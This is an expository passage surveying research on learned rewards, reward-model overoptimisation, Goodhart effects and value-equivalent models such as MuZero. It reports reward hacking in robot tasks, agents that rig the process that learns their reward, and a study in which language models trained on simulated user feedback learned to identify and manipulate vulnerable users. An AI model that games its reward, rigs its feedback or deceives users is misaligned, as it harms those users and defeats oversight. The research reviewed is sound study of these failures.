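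In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from in front in nearly all the training attempts. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to use the signed difference in position. The two measures give the same ranking when the spoon is in front of the mouth. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, however, the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth itself. The optimised policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The test pairs could not reveal either fault because they came from the same kinds of attempts as the training pairs.

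Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy, but removing information can also hurt performance. In one version of the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97.3 percent to 4.0 percent when the reward network received no information about the food, because the robot spilled the food and then brought the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without that information, so only the reward model needed it.

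In experiments by Tien and colleagues, a reward model's validation accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. When they added errors to the preference labels, some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 percent. Adding a penalty for straying from the training behaviour made the results even worse, although they suspect their version of the penalty was flawed.

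The study covers three simulated tasks, with small networks and only three training runs per result. Its main experiments also fixed the comparisons before training the policy. Christiano and colleagues saw similar failures when they fixed comparisons in advance. In Pong, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training lets raters see the spinning arm or the endless rally and mark it down. Raters can't correct a finished reward model this way when a search uses it, and searching harder can make the errors worse, which is known as overoptimisation.

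### Agents that influence their own reward

Collecting comparisons during training also has a drawback, because the agent's behaviour then affects which reward function it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that account for this when choosing actions.

The running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. It is easier to succeed in banking, so the goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and the goal of becoming a doctor yields a reward of 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose also that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal.

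| | Reward under banker's goal | Reward under doctor's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals, but it leaves the child with the doctor's goal and a reward of 1, while asking the mother leaves the child with the banker's goal and a reward of 9. A child who maximises the reward from whichever goal results will therefore ask the mother.

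A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the child's choice of which parent to ask completely determines this average. If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the average would be half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asked, so the process would be *unriggable*.

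It would still be *influenceable*, because when the parents disagree, the result depends on whom the child asks. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. This would be true if the parents always agreed.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays, and the agent normally gets a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to reverse this, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. With either choice, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

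They also trained agents in a small grid world based on the career example. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent's reward remained an equal mixture of the two goals until it asked. The agent learned never to ask and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 on its own mixed reward and −0.1 on the correct goal.

Unlike these agents, the one that Christiano and colleagues trained had little direct incentive to rig its reward predictions, because its learning algorithm raised the reward as currently predicted and gave no credit for changing later predictions. An agent that planned ahead using a model of its raters could have that incentive. Training on approval can produce manipulation even without a learned reward function. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained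 on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this would work on real people.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the note. However, designers must define all of this precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the process while the agent runs, the agent will almost certainly be able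 to rig it. Yet that flexibility lets raters correct a spinning arm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for systems that can change what people want, and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

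## Why does picking the highest score select for errors?

A company that has estimated the value of three projects will normally choose the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the company should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if its estimates are right on average. An estimate can be the highest because the project is good or because the company overestimated it, so picking the highest selects for overestimates as well as good projects.

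A company estimates the value of three projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the simplest case, all three projects are worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. On average, the company therefore expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 projects, the expected disappointment is about 2.

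The problem shrinks when the projects' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best project 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued to their original paper, which had given 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation.

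Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement of how good such projects usually are. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 2.5 whose error also has a variance of 1 then shrinks by half, to 1.25. An estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of only 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, so the project with the lower estimate is the better choice. If every estimate is equally uncertain, they all shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, so the correction makes the company's expectations realistic but does not improve its choice. Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction, objected that it is often unclear which prior to use.

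### One bad answer in a thousand

In best-of-N, the projects are answers and the estimates are a reward model's scores. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The highest-scoring of ten answers has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. With 1,000 answers, these figures rise to 4.58 and 2.29.

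Noise of this kind makes search less efficient. Picking by an error-free score would reach a quality of 2.29 with about 56 answers instead of 1,000. But more search still improves the result on average, because the winner's average quality is half its average score for any number of answers, and both keep rising as that number grows.

Now suppose one answer in a thousand is flawed. It has a quality of −5, and the reward model always gives it the highest score.

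| N | Expected quality, noise only | Chance that a flawed answer is among the N | Expected quality with flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.03 |
| 40 | 1.53 | 3.9% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −2.32 |

Expected quality peaks at a little over 40 answers. By about 350, best-of-N does no better than returning the first answer the policy writes, and beyond that it does worse.

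Testing this reward model on random pairs of answers would barely reveal the flaw. If noise were its only source of error, the model would pick the better of two answers 75 percent of the time. Flawed answers appear in only about one pair in 500, so they lower its accuracy by roughly 0.15 percentage points. Tien and colleagues trained robot rewards that also predicted ordinary comparisons well but failed under optimisation.

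The damage depends on where the errors fall in the ranking. If the flawed answers' scores were drawn at random from the same distribution as the others', a flawed answer would be selected only once in a thousand searches, and the expected quality at N = 1,000 would still be about 2.28. Search becomes harmful when errors are concentrated among the top scores, so that average quality falls as the score rises past some point.

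One reason to expect this concentration in learned rewards is that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The model's predictions are least reliable on such outputs, and superficial features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score.

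### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Using human raters would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, and scored the optimised answers with the gold model.

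They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy P and the initial policy Q:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible answers x. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N, it is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 nats for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

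As optimisation increased, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. A curve that peaked at N = 100 would return to its starting level at about N = 5 million. That decline is much more gradual than in the invented example above, where a single kind of answer caused all of the decline.

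Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies became unreliable more slowly under optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

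Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, as the first example shows. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons k times along the way would raise the final gold reward by βd log k, if α and β stay constant and the distances add up. They did not test this. By the same calculation, retraining would not affect the ordinary noise that lowers α.

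KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods because reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward.

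A gold reward model is a stand-in for people. The curves measure how far one neural network departs from another, and both networks used the GPT-3 architecture, so the two may share errors that people would not make. Raters may also prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. A gold model trained on their choices would learn the same preference, and its score could keep rising after performance on the true objective had begun to fall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second source of overoptimisation.

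### How much search the data can support

A developer who has collected M comparisons needs to know how hard to optimise against them. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

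where K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from the reference policy. When K is small, the budget limits the gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data limit it and further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with.

The theory treats each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and each comparison shows which of two answers is better. A two-part proof shows that no policy can beat the formula.

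The first half concerns the budget. A reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains 0 on average. A standard inequality says that for any quantity f, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Setting f to t times the gain, for any positive t, gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 with a perfect score comes close to this limit. Its KL divergence of 5.9 allows a gain of at most 3.44σ, and it achieves 3.24σ.

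M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Based on the data alone, the best estimate for every other answer is the average. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which yields at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues fully rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. The policy draws a random group of up to e^K relevant answers from this set and returns the best. Choosing one answer from the group uses at most K nats. When comparisons are noisy, the policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the growth law stays the same.

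They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward.

With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Plain log M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when the labels were noise-free. With either log M or √(log M), the return on extra data diminishes severely. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 percent, and doubling it from its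 value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

The practical rule is to set K at about log(pM). For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so N, the number of answers sampled, can grow roughly in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. But developers don't know p, which represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, so the rule can guide how fast they increase N, not where they start. The reported fits also test the height of the peak, not the value of K at which it occurs.

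The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. In the theory, an ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, the correction Smith and Winkler recommended. Optimising that score harder can't lower the expected reward. Optimising a trained network's score harder can, because the network also gives high scores to answers for which it has little evidence.

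The theory is also simpler than the experiment. Taken literally, it implies that the training comparisons would give no information about answers to the 128 new prompts, because those answers were not in the training pairs. The proxies did have some information about them because they generalised from similar answers, which the theory represents only through p. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the law with human preferences or policy training. As a substitute for policy training, they reweighted sampled answers by proxy score and got results similar to those from best-of-N.

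### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by subtracting a KL penalty from the proxy score, so that training maximises

average score − β × KL

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the curves above. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty.

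Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such a penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*. This means that the probability of an error larger than t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

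Suppose an answer from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy copies the reference policy 99 percent of the time, and the rest of the time gives an answer that scores above 1,000. Such answers average 1,500, so the policy's average score rises by about 15. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats, about a tenth of the divergence for best-of-10. If the policy instead gives an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, its average score rises by the same 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold further and giving such answers less often can keep the gain while bringing the KL penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

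If the high scores are due to errors, true quality barely changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With normally distributed scores, this method would be impractical, because producing scores above 1,000 one percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow large, which could still allow real improvement. They also show that heavy-tailed errors can erase the gains from search even without a KL penalty. Suppose errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, and a search accepts only answers that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the accepted answers falls back to the reference policy's average, because an extreme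 score almost always comes from an extreme error.

Under slightly stronger conditions, light-tailed errors allow unlimited improvement if they are independent of quality and quality itself has no upper limit. Independence is essential. In one counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is exactly right for answers whose quality is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it has a normal error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet as the threshold rises expected quality approaches only 1, instead of growing without limit. To score above 10 honestly, an answer must be 10 standard deviations better than average. A mediocre answer needs an error of 9 or a little more, which is only about 4.5 standard deviations and far more likely. Nearly all the accepted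 answers therefore come from inside the range, and they crowd towards its top, where the error needed is smallest. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their own assumptions lead to 1.)

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for word sequences that the larger model would score extremely high. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. It was so improbable that producing it one percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, so they can't rule out worse cases.

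If these results are typical, heavy tails probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that error and quality are dependent, because the features that earn undeserved score also make answers worse. They concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Capping the reward would prevent extreme scores, but it can distort the objective. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

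### Planning well for a slightly wrong reward

In the cases so far, the search picks from a set of answers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how the same rise and fall can occur in sequential decisions, even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works and there is no noise.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. An agent that walks the corridor from the first section takes its three steps with discounted frequencies of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Multiplying these by the rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and adding the results gives the return of 0.81. Every policy's return is a weighted sum of this kind, so a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of frequencies, and improving the policy means moving in that direction. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat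 sides, because an agent can be in only one state at a time.

As a two-dimensional example, consider a walker in a fenced field who wants to get as far north as possible but follows a faulty compass that points 60 degrees east of north. At first the compass helps, because every 10 metres she walks takes her 5 metres north. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. Every 10 metres she walks eastwards along it takes her about 6.4 metres in the compass's direction, but also 3.4 metres south. The compass error is the same as before, but the fence now blocks the northward movement that made following the compass useful.

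If the angle between the proxy and true reward is below 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the shape, improving the proxy always raises the true return at first. Each boundary the agent then meets can change its direction, so that further improvement on the proxy lowers the true return. This is less likely when the angle is smaller, so a slightly wrong reward is often harmless.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a second random reward. The true return fell at some point in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards and includes even tiny declines, so it does not estimate how often real systems fail. The declines were less severe for agents that gave less weight to future rewards.

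They also derived a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the agent should stop once its gain in proxy return per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the unobstructed gain. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. Her progress by the compass drops from 1 to 0.64 at the fence, which is below 0.87, so she should stop there.

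In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if most of them would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than the designer believes, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating that angle requires some independent access to the true objective, such as expert judgement.

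## How much must a planner's model get right?

Karwowski and colleagues studied agents that know exactly how their environment works. Outside board games, an agent usually has to learn a model of its environment from experience, and the model will be partly wrong. A planner can often do without much of the detail needed to predict the next state accurately, even though that accuracy is the obvious way to judge the model. For example, a robot crossing a room doesn't need to predict what the wallpaper will look like.

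Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined a weaker requirement. It is based on the Bellman update, a basic step in many planning methods. The update starts with any function v that gives each state a number, as a guess at the state's value. For a policy π, it replaces the guess for state s with

T_π v(s) = the average of r + γv(s′)

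where r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the state that step leads to. Repeating the update turns any initial guess into the value function of π. In the corridor problem from the first section, take the policy that always walks on and start with a guess of 0 everywhere. The first update gives the last square its value of 1, the second gives the square before it 0.9, and the third gives the start 0.81.

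A model is *value equivalent* to the environment with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if it produces the same updates as the environment for every policy in Π and every function in V.

### A model that skips the corridor

Suppose a learned model predicts that entering the corridor gives an immediate reward of 0.81 and ends the episode. The model correctly represents the nearby reward of 0.7 and the squares inside the corridor, but in the model no action leads from the start to those squares. An agent that walks the real corridor receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the model is wrong about the first reward, the last reward and the length of the episode. A planner that uses the model still compares 0.81 with 0.7 and correctly chooses the corridor.

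This shortcut model is value equivalent if V contains only the true value function, but not if V also contains the zero function. With the true value function, the environment's update for the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which matches the model's. With the zero function, the environment's update is 0, but the model's is still 0.81.

Adding policies or functions can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens when the rewards are known and the agent must learn only the transitions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a transition rule has 39,600 free numbers. Requiring agreement for all policies and ten independent functions leaves at most 36,000 of them free. With 100 independent functions, only the true transition rule remains.

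A small model benefits from the looser requirement because it can't represent everything. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, gives no extra weight to the transitions that affect value. Grimm and colleagues proved that it can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. They also compared the two approaches by fitting models of limited capacity to the same random behaviour, on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole on a cart. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially when capacity was most limited. In some of these tests, V consisted of the true value functions of random policies, which a real agent would first have to estimate.

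### Matching only the values of policies

The designer must choose V in this definition. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed that choice by comparing models after many updates instead of one, since the initial guess eventually stops affecting the result. A model is *properly* value equivalent for Π if every policy in Π has the same value function in the model as in the environment. The shortcut model meets this definition. Starting from a guess of 0, the model and the environment give different values after one update, but both give 0.81 after three.

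If Π contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that never chooses at random, a proper model is good enough for optimal planning. Let π be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the model, and let π* be one that is optimal in the environment. Then

real value of π = model value of π ≥ model value of π* = real value of π*

The two equalities hold because the model gives the correct value for both policies, and the inequality holds because π is optimal in the model. So π is also optimal in the environment. Π need not include policies that choose at random, because a standard decision problem of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy.

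Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee. A model that matches only the policy of taking the near reward could assign the corridor any value, and if that value is 0.3, the planner never enters the corridor.

Only a perfect model satisfies the original definition for all policies and all functions, but many models usually satisfy the proper version. Suppose the corridor's wallpaper changes colour at random. One function is 1 for red wallpaper and 0 for blue, so a model that satisfies the original definition for all functions has to predict the colour. No policy's value depends on the colour, so a proper model can get it wrong. In a grid world of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a proper model with many diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow, but its errors cancelled out and every policy still had the right value.

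### What happens when the reward changes

The shortcut model is correct only for the rewards and discount factor it was built for. The table compares it with a model that stores the corridor step by step, after someone changes one number in the task. The near reward stays at 0.7.

| Task | Real value of entering | Step-by-step model, after the same change | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
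| Final reward cut to 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| Discount factor cut to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Either change makes the nearer reward the better choice. The designer can update the step-by-step model by editing one number. The shortcut model has no final step to edit, so a planner that uses it keeps entering the corridor until someone refits the model.

Value-equivalent models are at a disadvantage when designers or raters keep revising the reward. A planner whose model predicts states can score the same predictions with the revised reward, but a value-equivalent model may have discarded information the new reward depends on. If the new reward penalises red wallpaper, for example, a model that never represented colour has to be retrained.

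### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero is the best-known system that plans with a model of this kind. Schrittwieser and colleagues built the model from three functions that they trained together:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the screen of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
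- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

The search calls the representation function once, for the present situation, and then works entirely with hidden states. Training starts from a recorded moment of play and runs the model forward five steps, using the actions the agent really took. At each step k the loss is

reward loss + value loss + policy loss

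The reward loss compares the predicted reward with the one the agent received. The value loss compares the value estimate with the return target described in the first section. The policy loss compares the predicted policy with the results of the tree search at that moment. If 40 of 50 simulations began by moving left, the target probability for left is 0.8. (A further term penalises large network weights.)

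The model only has to produce the right rewards, values and policies. Its hidden states don't have to correspond to real states, and the loss doesn't compare predicted screens with real ones.

MuZero learns to predict the environment's own rewards, so a perfect prediction in the boat race would only help the planner circle the lagoon. Value equivalence compares a model with those same rewards, so a model can satisfy it completely while the planner pursues the wrong objective.

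The guarantee for optimal planning also requires more than MuZero's training provides. Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that collects the data. The guarantee requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy, and an environment with 100 states and 4 actions has about 10^60 of those. As a partial remedy, they stored some of the agent's past policies and trained the model to match their values as well. This gave a small improvement across 57 Atari games.

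### Errors away from familiar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the error in MuZero's learned model. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For action sequences starting from states the agents visited, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total actually earned.

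Predictions for the agent's own behaviour were nearly exact one or a few steps ahead, but errors grew steadily with the horizon, which went up to ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. The researchers had trained the model over the same horizons, so it wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied its data.

The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search is unlikely to choose a better policy if the model undervalues it. The problem was less visible in Breakout, possibly because rewards differ little over five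 steps.

MuZero's search has a partial safeguard. At each node it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the action's average return so far, p is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the node and n is the number that took this action. The factor c changes only slowly. An untried action with a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus 90 times as large as one with a probability of 0.01, so the search spends most of its effort on actions the agent would probably take anyway. Researchers call these probabilities the *policy prior*.

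He and colleagues tested planning without the policy prior by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the search failed completely. In Cart Pole, it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true environment. With the policy prior restored, planning beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than it would have with the true environment. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy network alone.

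A search over all actions looks for the highest predicted return, so it tends to find sequences whose returns the model overestimates. The same selection effect misleads best-of-N sampling. The policy prior limits this problem by keeping the search close to behaviour that the training data cover, much as a KL penalty constrains a language model. In Cart Pole experiments, the prior reduced the model's error along the paths the search explored.

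These tests were harsher than normal use. Without a value network, the search had to follow the model for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole (trained on ten), 128 in Lunar Lander (trained on ten) and 32 in Breakout (trained on five). The complete MuZero agents, which used the value network, played much better with planning than without it throughout training. The experiment shows that the learned model can't support an unrestricted search on its own, but MuZero doesn't require this.

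### Most of the benefit comes during training

If the model is reliable only near the agent's usual behaviour, it is less obvious why planning with it helps. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of search in MuZero: supplying training targets, choosing actions while the agent gathers experience, and choosing actions in the final test. The eight training tasks were three arcade games (some similar to Pac-Man), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated robots. In the table, 0 percent is the score of an untrained policy and 100 percent is that of full MuZero.

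| Where the agent used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and in the final test | 100% |

An agent that searched throughout training but acted directly from its policy network in the final test kept about nine-tenths of the full score. Searching in the final test as well added 7.4 percentage points across the seven tasks other than Go. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, gained strongly from this added search.

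More search didn't help much either. With 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 in training, the median score on those seven tasks was 4.7 points below the normal setting. Errors that build up along longer imagined paths could explain the drop. But even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, extra simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points, so a better model would have added little. The agents were well trained, and their policy networks may already have learned most of what search could find.

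Errors in the value network can also spoil a search through a perfect model. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which expands actions in order without using the policy prior, and performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a search that tried each action once and picked the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than the policy network with no search. The value network had learned from states that the agent usually visited, so its estimates were worse for states that followed unlikely actions.

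When He and colleagues also trained MuZero's model to reproduce observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero behaved much the same. This suggests that the model's weaknesses come largely from limited experience, and that a model trained to predict everything would share many of them. The evidence covers only a few tasks, and He and colleagues still think richer training signals might help when data are scarce.

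In Go, a value-equivalent model can support much more search than was used to train it. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, then let it search for up to 10 seconds. It matched the playing strength of AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. But in Atari, improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the researchers suggested that a less accurate model might be the reason. The Go result measures playing strength, so it doesn't show that the model was accurate about moves that neither program would consider.

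### When the outcome depends on chance

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always produce the same next hidden state. Many real environments involve chance, and a natural extension is to let the model predict several possible next states with probabilities. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's loss is then *uncalibrated*, meaning that it can train the wrong model even with unlimited data and a network able to represent the right one.

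Suppose the corridor ends in a gate that is open 60 percent of the time. When the agent reaches the last square, it sees whether the gate is open. That square is worth 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. Entering the corridor is worth 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486, so the agent should take the near reward.

Let q be the probability of an open gate in the learned model. Training draws one outcome from the model and squares the difference between its value and the value of the outcome that really occurred. The result is 1 if the two outcomes differ and 0 if they match, so the average loss is

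0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

The correct model, with q = 0.6, has a loss of 0.48, while a model in which the gate is always open has a loss of 0.40. Training therefore pushes q towards 1, so the planner values the corridor at 0.81 and enters it.

The same loss can be split into three parts:

(q − 0.6)² + q(1 − q) + 0.24

The first part of the loss is the squared error in the expected value, which is what the loss should measure. The second is the variance of the model's predictions, which training can reduce by making the model overconfident. The third is the variance of the real outcomes, which training cannot change.

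Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, this leaves (q − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is lowest when q is the correct probability, 0.6. A similar problem in ordinary value learning is harder to fix because the second sample has to come from the real environment.

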